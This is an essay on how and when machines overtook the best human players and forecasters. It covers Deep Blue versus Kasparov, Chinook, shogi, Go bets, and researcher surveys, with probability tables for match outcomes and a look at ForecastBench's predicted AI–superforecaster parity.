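At the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, after working for up to three days on some problems. A year later a Google system scored 35, the threshold for gold, within the contestants' time limit, and the Olympiad's own markers graded it. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models, but it had recruited three former medallists to do the grading. The Olympiad's president said the organizers could not check how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. Five contestants got full marks that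 year.

The programming contests of 2025 were just as close. In July, the Japanese company AtCoder held a ten-hour final on a single optimization problem. The programmer Przemysław Dębiak finished first in the official standings, and an OpenAI model finished second. In September, at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the best university team solved 11 of 12 problems. Google reported that its system solved 10, and OpenAI reported that its system solved all 12. Both systems ran alongside the contest but were not ranked in it, so the claim that a machine would have won rests on the companies' own comparison.

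The most complete record from 2026 comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players move armies on a grid and see only the area around their own territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that trained for seven days on four graphics processors, then played on the game's public ladder for two months at the normal pace of one action every half second.

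The program finished first in all ten of the site's official weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Straka and colleagues also compiled its results up to 20 September 2026 against the two highest-rated people. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu by 32 to 18. The researchers did the selection and calculations, but the games are public, so anyone can check them.

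Straka and colleagues call the program superhuman, and it is clearly the strongest player on the ladder, but its lead is small by the standards of Go or chess. The two scores correspond to 180 and 100 rating points, and the best people still won 26% and 36% of their games. Programs for the game are improving quickly. In 2025, two of the same researchers described a learning program that had reached the top 25 on the ladder. The new program beat it 22–1, a difference of more than 500 points. Another gain of about 330 points over Mithraaaa would close the window.

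## When one match fixes the date

A machine's first match win over the champion can come years before or after the crossing, because its timing also depends on luck, the length of the match and how often people arrange matches.

### The odds of winning from behind

Take a machine rated 100 points below the champion. Its expected score is 0.36 per game, which it could reach by winning 20% of its games, drawing 32% and losing 48%. It wins a six-game match if it wins more games than it loses. The chance of exactly *a* wins and *b* losses is

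6! / (a! × b! × (6 − a − b)!) × 0.20^a × 0.48^b × 0.32^(6 − a − b)

Adding this up over every case in which *a* is larger than *b* gives 13%. The same sum for other gaps, with draws held at 32%, gives these rounded figures:

| Machine's rating minus the champion's | Machine wins the match | Match is tied | Champion wins the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | 2% | 4% | 94% |
| −100 | 13% | 13% | 74% |
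| 0 | 40% | 19% | 40% |
| +100 | 74% | 13% | 13% |

A machine exactly level with the champion therefore wins its match less than half the time. The figures treat the games as independent and depend on the share of draws. If half the games were draws, the machine 100 points behind would win 9% of its matches instead of 13%.

The weaker side is less likely to win a longer match. The machine that is 100 points behind wins 20% of single games, 13% of six-game matches, about 8% of twelve-game matches and about 3% of 24-game matches. Playing more matches raises its chance of winning at least one. For six-game matches, that chance is 34% over three matches and 56% over six.

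How fast the machine gains on the human determines how many attempts it gets while the contest is close. Suppose they play a six-game match every year, starting when the machine is 200 points behind, and one match takes place exactly when they are equally strong.

| Relative rate (points a year) | First match win comes before the crossing | At the crossing | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70% | 12% | 18% |
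| 50 | 39% | 25% | 36% |
| 200 | 2% | 40% | 59% |

A machine that gains 25 rating points a year on its human opponent takes eight years to close the last 200 points, and it will probably win a match by luck in one of those years. At that rate, about 80% of first wins come between five years before the ratings cross and one year after. At 200 points a year, 95% come when the ratings cross or one year later.

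Yearly matches are a generous assumption, since a reigning chess champion played a computer over six or more games only four times between 1996 and 2006. When matches are that rare, a machine can also become stronger than the champion years before a match shows it.

### The 1996 match

Kasparov beat Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, in two fast games in 1989. The developers then spent seven years preparing for another attempt, in Philadelphia in February 1996.

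Deep Blue won the first game. Kasparov won the second, and the next two were draws, so the match stood at 2–2. In the fifth game Kasparov offered a draw after 23 moves. The Deep Blue team declined, and the machine lost. Kasparov also won the sixth game, for a final score of 4–2. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that most people thought Kasparov had grown stronger as the match went on and would have dominated a longer one.

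Those six games were the only ones this version of Deep Blue played at full size under tournament conditions. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that a smaller version with 24 chess chips played three grandmasters in preparation for the match. It scored 2½ out of 6 and lost both games to Joel Benjamin, whom the team later hired.

For the rematch, the Deep Blue team raised the number of chess chips from 216 to 480 and redesigned the part that evaluates positions, increasing its features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. Some of the new features addressed specific problems found in the earlier games against Kasparov. The team considered the search good enough and spent most of the time between the matches on evaluation.

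The gain in speed was smaller than you would expect from the number of chips. The 1996 machine searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. The 1997 machine averaged 126 million in its longer searches during the match, and came close to the often-quoted 200 million only in quiet positions. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in speed adds 242 rating points, so an increase of about 1.7 times adds roughly 55.

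### The 1997 rematch

The rematch took place in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997, with a prize fund of $1.1 million. Kasparov's rating was 2820, his highest until then, and most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six.

Kasparov won the first game in 45 moves. Deep Blue's 44th move was later disputed. By one account, a bug sent the machine into a loop, and it escaped by playing a random legal move. Kasparov supposedly mistook the pointless move for deep calculation and was still unsettled the next day. He denies that anxiety about the move affected his play.

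The evidence for this story is thin. The fault cannot have helped Deep Blue directly, because the machine lost the game one move later. Schaeffer and Plaat, who wrote soon after the match, describe Kasparov as exuberant after the first game and say that the machine had played exactly as he expected. A week after the match, Kasparov blamed his defeat on the second game, which he said had left "a scar in my memory".

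Deep Blue played the second game in a slow, patient style that people thought computers could not manage. Its 37th move, a quiet bishop move, troubled Kasparov most. Deep Blue could have gone after a pawn with its queen instead, and he thought only the best players in the world would resist doing so. He suggested that a person might have intervened.

Schaeffer and Plaat give a simpler explanation. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of its usual three. Its search first favored the queen move, but deeper search showed that Kasparov would get good play in return for the lost material. The bishop move kept the gains without allowing him that play, and Deep Blue could search deeply enough to find this. IBM denied any intervention during play and said that its staff had changed the program only between games, which the rules allowed. It refused Kasparov's request for printouts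 of the machine's logs but later published the logs online.

Kasparov resigned the second game after Deep Blue's 45th move. Chess players on the internet soon found that he could have forced a draw by checking the white king endlessly. Deep Blue had allowed the draw by moving its king to the wrong square, because the drawing line went slightly beyond its search depth. Kasparov's assistants waited until lunch the next day to tell him. He thought for five minutes and agreed that he had missed it. He later said he had never before resigned a drawn position.

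The next three games were draws, and Kasparov had chances in all of them. In the third he built a strong position but gave up a pawn and never came close to winning. In the fourth he missed at least one win while short of time. Analysts later found a win for him in the fifth as well. With one game left, the score was 2½–2½.

The last game lasted 19 moves and less than an hour. On his seventh move, Kasparov, playing Black, attacked a white knight with a pawn. Deep Blue gave up the knight for a pawn, a well-known reply that trapped the black king in the centre. Schaeffer and Plaat think that Kasparov played two familiar moves in the wrong order, and they describe a look of horror on his face. Kasparov later said he had chosen the dubious line on purpose, reasoning that a computer would not give up a knight without a concrete gain. Either way, Deep Blue won the deciding game because of an opening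 that Kasparov rarely played.

Kasparov asked for another match and IBM refused. According to AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022), the company retired the machine within months. Reports that IBM dismantled it immediately seem wrong, since in other accounts it ran for several more years. Hsu, who had the right to use the design without IBM, also turned down a rematch.

### Which side was stronger in 1997

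Regan's estimates, based on move quality, put Deep Blue ahead of Kasparov in both matches. With the two sides' margins of error combined, the gap was 305 ± 309 points in 1996 and 265 ± 322 in 1997, so both ranges include zero.

The central figures are also hard to reconcile with the results. A machine 305 points ahead should have scored about 5.1 out of 6 in 1996, but Deep Blue scored 2. A machine 265 points ahead should have scored 4.9 in 1997, but it scored 3½. We would expect such shortfalls if the method favours machines.

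The results alone suggest that Deep Blue and Kasparov were close in strength. Deep Blue scored 5½ points out of 12 over the two matches, which corresponds to a rating 29 Elo points below Kasparov's. The 95% range runs from about 200 points below to 130 above, and the calculation treats the 1996 and 1997 machines as one player.

The 1997 victory by itself is weak evidence that the machine was as strong as its opponent. According to the table above, an equally strong machine wins such a match about three times as often as one that is 100 points behind. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the match should afterwards have put the chance that the machine was equally strong at 75%, leaving a 25% chance that it was 100 points behind.

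In his foreword to *Man Versus Machine*, by Müller and Schaeffer (2018), Kramnik writes that Kasparov was "still a much stronger player" in 1997 and lost his nerve. While preparing for his own match against Deep Fritz, Kramnik went through the six games with Fritz running on a laptop. When a move depended on deep calculation, Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten. When it depended on positional judgment, he thought Fritz's choice was usually slightly better. He was shocked that Kasparov had lost.

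Kramnik is not a neutral judge, since he had worked with Kasparov and later lost to a computer himself. A weakness of his test is that he judged Deep Blue's moves several years later, with a stronger program to help him. But his view fits the missed draw in the second game and the missed wins in the fourth and fifth. Schaeffer and Plaat interpret the errors differently, pointing out that most classic games contain flaws and that Deep Blue had outplayed Kasparov throughout the second game.

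### If Kasparov had held on

If Kasparov had found the draw in the second game and every other result had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. If he had also avoided his opening mistake in the last game and drawn it, he would have won 3½–2½. Winning either the fourth or the fifth game, where he missed wins, would also have tied the match. A draw in the second game might have improved his later results too, since he said that game had spoiled his concentration for the rest of the match.

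If Kasparov had won in 1997 and IBM had then ended the project, the first machine to win a match against a reigning champion would have been Deep Fritz in 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's actual win. The matches of 2002 and 2003 were all tied. IBM would have had reasons to stop, because it would have lost to Kasparov three times and the project had already run for years without earning direct revenue.

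There are better reasons to think that IBM would have tried again. It had come back after the defeats of 1989 and 1996. Schaeffer and Plaat cite IBM's claim that the 1996 match brought it more than $250 million worth of free advertising, although Deep Blue lost. IBM's share price rose by more than $4 after the machine won the second game of the rematch. In an interview that Müller and Schaeffer quote, Campbell says that someone at the company had seen that it could gain a lot of recognition in the end. IBM had little to gain from another match once it had won, but after a narrow defeat it could still have hoped for that recognition.

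The machine also had room to improve. Campbell and colleagues describe a connector on each chess chip for extra hardware, which they ran out of time to use. The hardware would have let the chips store positions they had already examined and recognize them again. It would also have supported null-move search, which skips a player's turn to test whether a position is so good that it needs no further study. Regan names null-move search as one of two techniques behind much of the later progress in software. Another doubling of speed would have added perhaps 60 to 70 points.

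If the next machine had been level with Kasparov, it would have had a 40% chance of winning one match and a nearly two-in-three chance of winning at least one of two. If it had been 100 points ahead, it would have had a 74% chance of winning a single match. So if IBM had continued, the machine's first victory would probably have come before 2000. This assumes that Kasparov would have agreed to play and would have improved less than the machine. During the 1996 match, he had studied the program's weaknesses and used them to win.

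With the same programs and players, small changes could also have moved the first match win over a reigning champion to as early as 1996 or as late as 2006. In 1996 Deep Blue was level after four games and could have been level after five if its team had accepted a draw. In 2002 Deep Fritz would have won its match if Kramnik had lost one more half-point.

### A title without a win, and a claim without a match

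In draughts, illness decided when the contest stopped being competitive. Chinook drew all four of its games against Tinsley at the 1990 United States championship and finished second to him, which earned it the right to challenge for his world title. Müller and Schaeffer note that one of Chinook's four losses in the 1992 title match was a default caused by technical problems, and that another came in the last game, when the program took risks in an all-out attempt to win. Without those two games, the score would have been two wins each.

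The two met again in August 1994. After six draws, Tinsley withdrew because of his health and gave up the title to Chinook, the University of Alberta's program, which had not won a game in the match. He died the following year. The acknowledgments of *Man Versus Machine* nevertheless describe Chinook as having won against the human champion in 1994.

Six draws are very weak evidence of who was stronger. In 1992 about 85% of the games between Tinsley and Chinook were draws. At that rate, two players would draw six games in a row more than a third of the time, whether they were equal or slightly unequal. If Tinsley had stayed healthy, the match might have gone either way, and Chinook might have needed several more years to take the title from him. No later result can settle the question, because Tinsley was no longer there to play.

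Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board for the other side, had the reverse problem. In October 2015 the Information Processing Society of Japan announced the end of its project to build a program that could beat the top professionals, saying that, statistically, computer shogi had already reached that goal, though no program had played a match against the leading player, Yoshiharu Habu. In the spring of 2017 the program Ponanza won both games of a match against Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin, one of shogi's most prestigious titles.

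The society's method depends less on luck than a six-game match does, because it can use many games against many opponents. It also doesn't need a sponsor or a willing champion. But it assumes that a program which beats other professionals would also beat the best one, and the cycle among Go programs that Balduzzi and colleagues describe gives some reason to doubt this. The date of the announcement also depends on when the society chose to look at the evidence and how certain it wanted to be. The 2017 match is consistent with the society's claim, although two games could not have confirmed it.

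### What a single match can move

One missed draw or one illness can shift the date of a first win over a champion or the transfer of a title by years, but it hardly affects the rating trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best program on the SSDF list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. It found no jump equal to ten or more years of normal progress, and the largest, in 2008, equaled four years. Deep Blue was never on the list, so its match against Kasparov could not have affected these ratings.

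Adding Deep Blue's 1997 result would not have changed the fitted crossing date much either. In an example with one computer rating a year from 1985 to 2006, rising by 50 points a year to 2902, the fitted line is at about 2450 in 1997. Regan's estimate of 2850 for Deep Blue is 400 points higher. Replacing the 1997 rating with that estimate raises the fitted line in 2006 by about 25 points, which makes the crossing six months earlier. If Kasparov had won the match 3½–2½, Deep Blue's performance rating would have been 116 points lower. That would change the fitted crossing by less than two months, but it might have changed the date of the first match victory by nine years.

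A single game also matters less in a large tournament. The Aegon tournaments, held in The Hague each year from 1986 to 1997, matched equal numbers of people and computers, and every game was between a person and a machine. In 1988 the people won 53–43. The computers first finished ahead in 1993, by 98½–93½, a lead that changing one result would not have overturned. They tied the next year at 114 points each and won the last three events, the final one only narrowly. Müller and Schaeffer caution that the line-ups varied too much from year to year for a scientific comparison, and the human side grew stronger over time. Most of the human players were also well below Kasparov's level, so these events show when computers overtook strong players in general, which happened before they overtook him.

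A match can still affect the trend by changing how much people invest or how they train. Campbell estimated that IBM's money put Deep Blue several years ahead of ordinary computers. But the commercial programs that later passed the best human rating improved at a similar pace before and after 1997.

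## How well people forecast the crossing

In the two-rate model, a forecaster who knows the present gap and the relative rate can calculate when the machine will draw level. Most chess forecasters knew neither number and relied on judgement. Others bet money on a date, extended a trend line or combined the guesses of many researchers.

### Judgement

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon made the forecast in a speech to operations researchers, which was published in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on an economics blog, reproduces their reasons. Programs had begun to solve problems by rules of thumb instead of exhaustive calculation. Simon and Newell's own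 program could prove theorems, another played a fair game of checkers, and several could play basic chess. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few".

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 40 years after the speech. Going from a beginner's rating of 800 to a champion's rating of about 2700 in ten years would have required programs to gain 190 points a year, five times their average gain from 1957 to 2019. Simon and Newell had no past program ratings from which to estimate how fast programs would improve.

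Simon never accepted that the forecast had failed. L. Stephen Coles, in *Computer Chess*, an article in Dr. Dobb's magazine, recalls asking him about it in the 1960s. Simon seemed embarrassed, but said he had assumed that more researchers would work on chess, and that the forecast still held if the ten years were counted as ten years' worth of effort. This defence is hard to test, because he had not said in advance how much effort he meant. In 1998 he told a computer scientist who had e-mailed him for a reference that the four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

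Kasparov made the opposite mistake. In 1989 the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie* told him that two top grandmasters had lost to computers and asked whether a computer would ever be world champion. The chess historian Edward Winter, in *Chess and Computers*, translates part of the answer as "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" Kasparov argued that human intelligence includes intuition and imagination, and asked whether anyone could picture a machine writing a novel.

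Kasparov lost a game to Deep Blue less than seven years after his 1989 argument, and lost a match to it in 1997. The ratings available in 1989 already pointed to a date in the mid-1990s. Deep Thought was rated 2552, between 200 and 250 points below him. If machines gained 38 points a year and the best human gained 2, a machine would catch up in six or seven years. Kasparov's argument was about how machines think, which is weak evidence of how fast their results improve.

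Some less famous forecasts from the period were better. In 1963 Moscow television asked three grandmasters whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. Yuri Averbakh thought that in about 35 years scientists could build a machine able to compete with masters and even grandmasters. A machine beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, about ten years earlier than he predicted. David Bronstein guessed that people and machines would have separate championships by 2000, which is roughly what happened. Vasily Smyslov thought a machine could not outplay a person, just as a mechanical composer could not rival human imagination. In 2004, after checking his own best games with a computer, he said the computer could outdo anyone.

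In 1963, the American writers I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg expected people to keep the chess title "for centuries to come", unless someone built a "fantastic superspeed electronic brain". Deep Blue arguably met that condition within 34 years. Bobby Fischer wrote in 1968 that a computer could eventually become champion, but hoped it would not happen in his lifetime.

It is easier to forecast the order in which computers will beat the best human players at different games than to forecast the dates. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that Go would be harder to program than chess (quoted in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*). He thought programmers would have to either formalize the principles of good strategy or design a program that could learn. He was right about the order, and AlphaGo was a program that learned.

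### Bets

Both sides of a bet have to state what would count as winning. In 1952, according to Winter, a designer of the CRC-102 computer claimed it could play unbeatable chess. Donald Jacobs, who ran a rival company, offered to bet $1,000 that he could beat it over 20 games. The computer's side declined, saying the machine was urgently needed for defence work.

The best-known bet in computer chess began at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. John McCarthy, another founder of artificial intelligence, lost a game to the Scottish champion, David Levy, and told him that a program could beat him within ten years. Levy had easily beaten a program a few weeks earlier and thought the prediction was nonsense. He offered to bet £500, more than half his annual salary of £895, as he recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Their host, the researcher Donald Michie,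 took on half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

Others joined the bet over the next few years. Seymour Papert of MIT, who thought a program could beat Levy within five years, put in £250, and so did the chess programmer Ed Kozdrowicki. Around 1974 Michie doubled his stake, which brought the total to £1,250. He planned to work on a chess program, and made a side bet that he would help develop the one that beat Levy.

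Levy played the deciding match in Toronto in August 1978 against Chess 4.7, which ran on a powerful mainframe in Minneapolis. He checked each position for tricks within the next few moves, then made quiet moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for the program to calculate. He played too quietly in the first game and barely escaped with a draw. He then won two games and, feeling safe, tried a sharp, unsound opening in the fourth to see what would happen, and lost. He returned to quiet play in the fifth and won the match 3½–1½, with the sixth game unplayed.

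That score corresponds to a lead of 147 rating points. Levy thought the real difference was at least 200, because he had taken an unnecessary risk in the game he lost. McCarthy paid up and wrote that he didn't mind losing the bet. He had expected an intelligent program to win, and was sorry that the progress had come from programs that simply examined huge numbers of positions.

Levy then bet $1,000 that he would last another five years, and won that bet too. In 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, the computer world champion, 4–0, though one game may have been a forfeit. He could see programs improving and made no more bets, but he and the magazine *Omni* offered $5,000 to the first team whose program beat him in a match. Deep Thought did so at the end of 1989, winning 4–0, the score Levy had predicted.

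McCarthy's ten-year forecast took 21 years to come true. Ratings suggest the delay in playing strength was shorter. Levy was rated about 2365 in 1978, and machines reached 2200 in 1981 and 2500 in 1988, so they probably passed his level around 1985. By then he had practised beating them and had a strategy that worked against programs of similar strength.

### A bet on Go

The Go bet was decided by a margin of about a year. In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, asked programmers and others when a program would reach 1-dan, the level of a strong amateur. According to the website computer-go.info, the researcher John Tromp found the answers too optimistic. He wrote that he would happily bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook took the bet for $1,000.

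They played in London at the end of December 2010. Cook could not use Zen, probably the strongest program, because its programmer did not want it to take part. Tromp beat another program, Many Faces of Go, 4–0. In January 2012 he played Zen and lost 3–1, as the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports.

Tromp won his bet on a 13-year forecast by about one year, and he might have lost if Zen had been available. The result of a bet like this is a poor measure of forecasting skill, because the payout is the same whether the forecast is right by a month or by a century.

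### Trend lines

In late 1993, Coles published a chart showing the ratings of chess programs since 1950 alongside the best human ratings. By his estimate, programs had gained 800 points in 20 years, or 40 points a year, while the best human ratings had risen by 2 points a year. This is the two-rate model with h = 2. He extended both lines by about four years and found that they met in 1997, at a rating of about 2820.

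Deep Blue did beat Kasparov in 1997, and Coles's figure of 2820 was within 30 points of Kasparov's rating at the time. Some of this accuracy was luck. To reach 2820 in 1997 at 40 points a year, the machine line must have been at about 2660 in 1993, but Coles rates the strongest machine that year, Deep Thought II, at just over 2550. Starting from 2550, the same two rates would have put the crossing in 2000. By the SSDF list, the crossing for programs on ordinary computers came in 2005 or 2006.

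Coles then set aside his own trend and guessed that the crossing would come in 1994, because IBM was planning a machine with 1,000 processors that would examine a billion positions a second. People speculated that it would be rated 3400. The machine that played in 1996 was at most a tenth as fast as planned.

He also misjudged how long the contest would stay close. He expected machines to be "orders of magnitude" better than people by the end of the century, and the public to be bored by their games. At his own rates, the machine would gain 38 points a year on the best human. It would need more than 13 years after the crossing to build a lead of 512 points, so the contest would have stopped being competitive in about 2010. In 2002 and 2003, human champions were still drawing their matches against machines.

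The chart in Hans Moravec's *Agony to ecstasy* (1998) looks similar, but he published it after Deep Blue had won, so it was not a forecast of the chess crossing. It shows ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. Moravec attributes the rise mainly to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could examine. That is seven tenfold steps for 1,900 points, or about 270 points per step, slightly more than the 242 that Thompson and colleagues found. Both figures overstate the effect of hardware because they include gains that came from better programs.

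Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power to forecast when machines would match other human skills. On his scale, chess machines matched the champion with about 3% of the processing power of a human brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with 3% efficiency, and concluded that general-purpose computers would begin to match people at more common skills in the following decades. The chess result is weak support for this because he had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, and 1% or 10% would have been just as easy to accept.

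### Surveys of researchers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In May and June 2016, they asked when 32 AI milestones would become feasible, putting each milestone to a random group of a few dozen respondents.

AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months earlier, so the Go milestone was harder, requiring a program to "defeat the best Go players" while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". According to the question, Lee had probably played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo had played a hundred million against itself, or 2,000 times as many. The median forecast was 17.6 years, or about the beginning of 2034. AlphaGo's later wins don't show that this forecast was wrong, because none of them met the training condition.

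Forecasts for poker and Atari video games can be scored because the poker program Pluribus beat top professionals in July 2019 and DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 repeat of the survey and checks the earlier answers.

The size of the error depends on how researchers combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the probabilities for each year and took the year when the average reached 50%. That gave 8.8 years for Atari, or early 2025. Zhang and colleagues described each person's curve by two numbers and took the median of each number, which gave late 2033. The 2016 Atari forecast was about five years too late by the first method and almost fourteen by the second. The poker forecast was less than a year too late by the first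 method and two years by the second.

The 2019 survey's Atari forecast was only slightly better. Its respondents expected the milestone in 2024, although most of them answered just five or six months before DeepMind announced its result.

Other milestones took longer than expected. In 2016 the respondents thought *Angry Birds*, in which players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, would be the easiest of the games. They expected a program to beat the best players in three years, or a little over four by the second method, but none had by January 2022. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 forecasts implied 3.92 milestones would be met by that date, and two were. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65, and one was met.

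The test behind those favorable totals was not strict. The 95% range for the 2016 forecast ran from one milestone to seven, so almost any plausible outcome would have fallen within it. The survey had also asked when a well-funded laboratory could reach a milestone within a year if it chose to, but the scoring counted only published results. If nobody tried to build a better *Angry Birds* player, the forecast would look too early even if it was right about what was feasible.

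Researchers' forecasts for mathematics also changed quickly. In 2016 their median forecast for when machines would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an American contest for undergraduates, was 33.8 years away, or about 2050. The 2019 respondents expected it 29 years earlier than the first group had. In 2025 a Google system reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which makes 2050 look far too late, although that is a different contest and the best human contestants did better.

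### Steady trends and changes of method

The table compares the wait forecasters expected with the actual wait. Where the 2016 survey has two figures, they come from the two ways of combining answers.

| Forecast | Made in | Years expected | Years it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine becomes chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 10 | 40 to the match win, 49 to the rating crossing |
| Machine competes with grandmasters (Averbakh) | 1963 | 35 | 25 |
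| Program beats Levy in a match (McCarthy) | 1968 | 10 | 21 |
| Machine beats Kasparov in a match (Kasparov) | 1989 | Never | 8 |
| Machine draws level with the champion (Coles's trend line) | 1993 | 4 | 4 to the match win, 12 or 13 to the rating crossing |
| The same (Coles's guess) | 1993 | 1 | The same |
| Program wins at poker (2016 survey) | 2016 | 4 or 5 | 3 |
| Program beats people at all Atari games (2016 survey) | 2016 | 9 or 17 | 4 |
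| Program beats the best *Angry Birds* players (2016 survey) | 2016 | 3 or 4 | More than 5 |

The worst errors came from people who had no measured rate of improvement. Simon and Newell had only a few chess programs that could barely play. The 2016 respondents knew that a program had beaten professional game testers on 47% of the Atari games in 2015, but the method was new and they had little evidence of how fast it would improve. Simon and Newell overestimated the speed of progress and the Atari respondents underestimated it, so forecasters without a measured rate can't correct their errors by moving every date in the same direction.

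Chess forecasts became more accurate once machines had ratings and were steadily closing the gap with human players. *ComputerChess History*, an essay from before Kasparov's defeat, said that beating him might take a few more years but was inevitable. But Berliner's group in 1990 and Sonas in 2003, who also had ratings to work with, wrongly concluded from small samples that progress would stall.

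In Go, the trend itself changed. From 1987 a Taiwanese foundation offered prizes for programs that could beat trainee professionals, including more than a million dollars for a win without a handicap. When the prizes ended in 2001, according to computer-go.info, programs had won only those for handicaps of 11 stones or more. The best programs of the time could make little use of faster processors, so *a* in the two-rate model was close to zero. After Monte Carlo tree search was introduced in 2006, faster hardware began to make programs stronger.

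Programs then needed fewer stones almost every year. One beat a professional with nine stones in 2008, and the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* records later wins with seven, six and, in March 2012, four. A straight line through those four results reaches zero in about 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Adding Crazy Stone's four-stone win in early 2014 moves the date to about 2018. These were mostly single games against different professionals, so the line's accuracy is partly luck. But someone who drew it in 2012 would have predicted the crossing to within a year or two, while the prize results of 2001 did not suggest that it was only 15 years away.

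The neural networks in AlphaGo were a second change of method, which the trend to 2014 did not account for. AlphaGo still beat Lee Sedol only about two years earlier than that trend predicted, because programs were already close to professional strength. The neural networks had a much larger effect on the length of the contest, since humans stopped being competitive almost as soon as AlphaGo had caught up with them.

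The overall accuracy of forecasts is hard to judge because people remember the striking failures. Simon and Newell's ten years and Kasparov's "never" appear in many histories of computer chess, but Averbakh's estimate and Bronstein's guess do not. Retelling can also make a forecast stronger than it was. Coles quotes Simon as predicting that a computer would "routinely" beat the best player, but the original does not include that word. Remembering only the successes is just as misleading. Coles looks like an excellent forecaster if we remember his trend line and forget that he preferred 1994.

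Surveys avoid most of this problem because they fix the list of milestones before anyone knows which ones programs will reach. Someone who remembered only Atari would think researchers' forecasts were far too cautious, while someone who remembered only *Angry Birds* would think they were far too optimistic.

Forecasts about artificial intelligence in general have a worse record. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when it would arrive. The expert predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier ones that had already failed. The most common prediction was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. These forecasters had nothing like a rating list, so they could not check each year whether the gap was closing at the rate they had assumed.

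## Human and AI forecasters: a crossing predicted in advance

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, forecast that AI would match the best human forecasters in November 2026. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reached that date by extending a straight line, as Coles had done for chess in 1993. The forecast could be checked within about a year.

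The contestants estimate the probability of future events, such as whether a company will go public by a certain day. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, compete against large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Some models are given only a standard prompt, while others are part of purpose-built systems that search for news, follow a research routine and often combine the answers of several models.

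### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. If it rains, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if it stays dry, the score is 0.64. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster averages 0, and someone who always answers 50% averages 0.25.

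Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by giving the probability they believe. If it rains on eight out of ten days, a forecaster who says 80% every day averages 0.16, compared with 0.20 for saying 100% and 0.17 for saying 70%.

### ForecastBench and its parity date

The Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems answer 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots over 30 days than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally.

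The human comparison group is much smaller. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), 39 superforecasters answered a single set of questions on 21 July 2024. AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the Institute adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions. For market questions, it measures difficulty by how well the market price predicted the outcome.

After this adjustment, superforecasters scored 0.081 in October 2025, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. A forecaster who put 72% on the correct answer to every question would score about 0.08, and one who put 68% on it would score about 0.10. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate the gap of 0.020 would close in 1.25 years.

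The date depends on where those 1.25 years begin. Counting from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025 gives May 2026, and counting from the October results gives early 2027. Bastani and colleagues projected November 2026 from their trend line, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They contrasted this with public guesses by the statistician Nate Silver, who had expected parity in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who had expected it in one to two.

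The Institute then opened the benchmark to outside teams. In January 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, put the gap at 0.017 and did not change the predicted date of the crossing.

| Questions | Parity date forecast in October 2025 | Parity date forecast in January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 (November 2025 to April 2027) | June 2026 | AI systems drew level in May 2026 |
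| Market | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) | August 2026 | An AI system first ranked higher on 29 June 2026 |
| All | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) | No significant difference in July 2026 |

The combined date is later than the date for either kind of question, probably because different models led on the two kinds, while a high combined score requires one model to be good at both.

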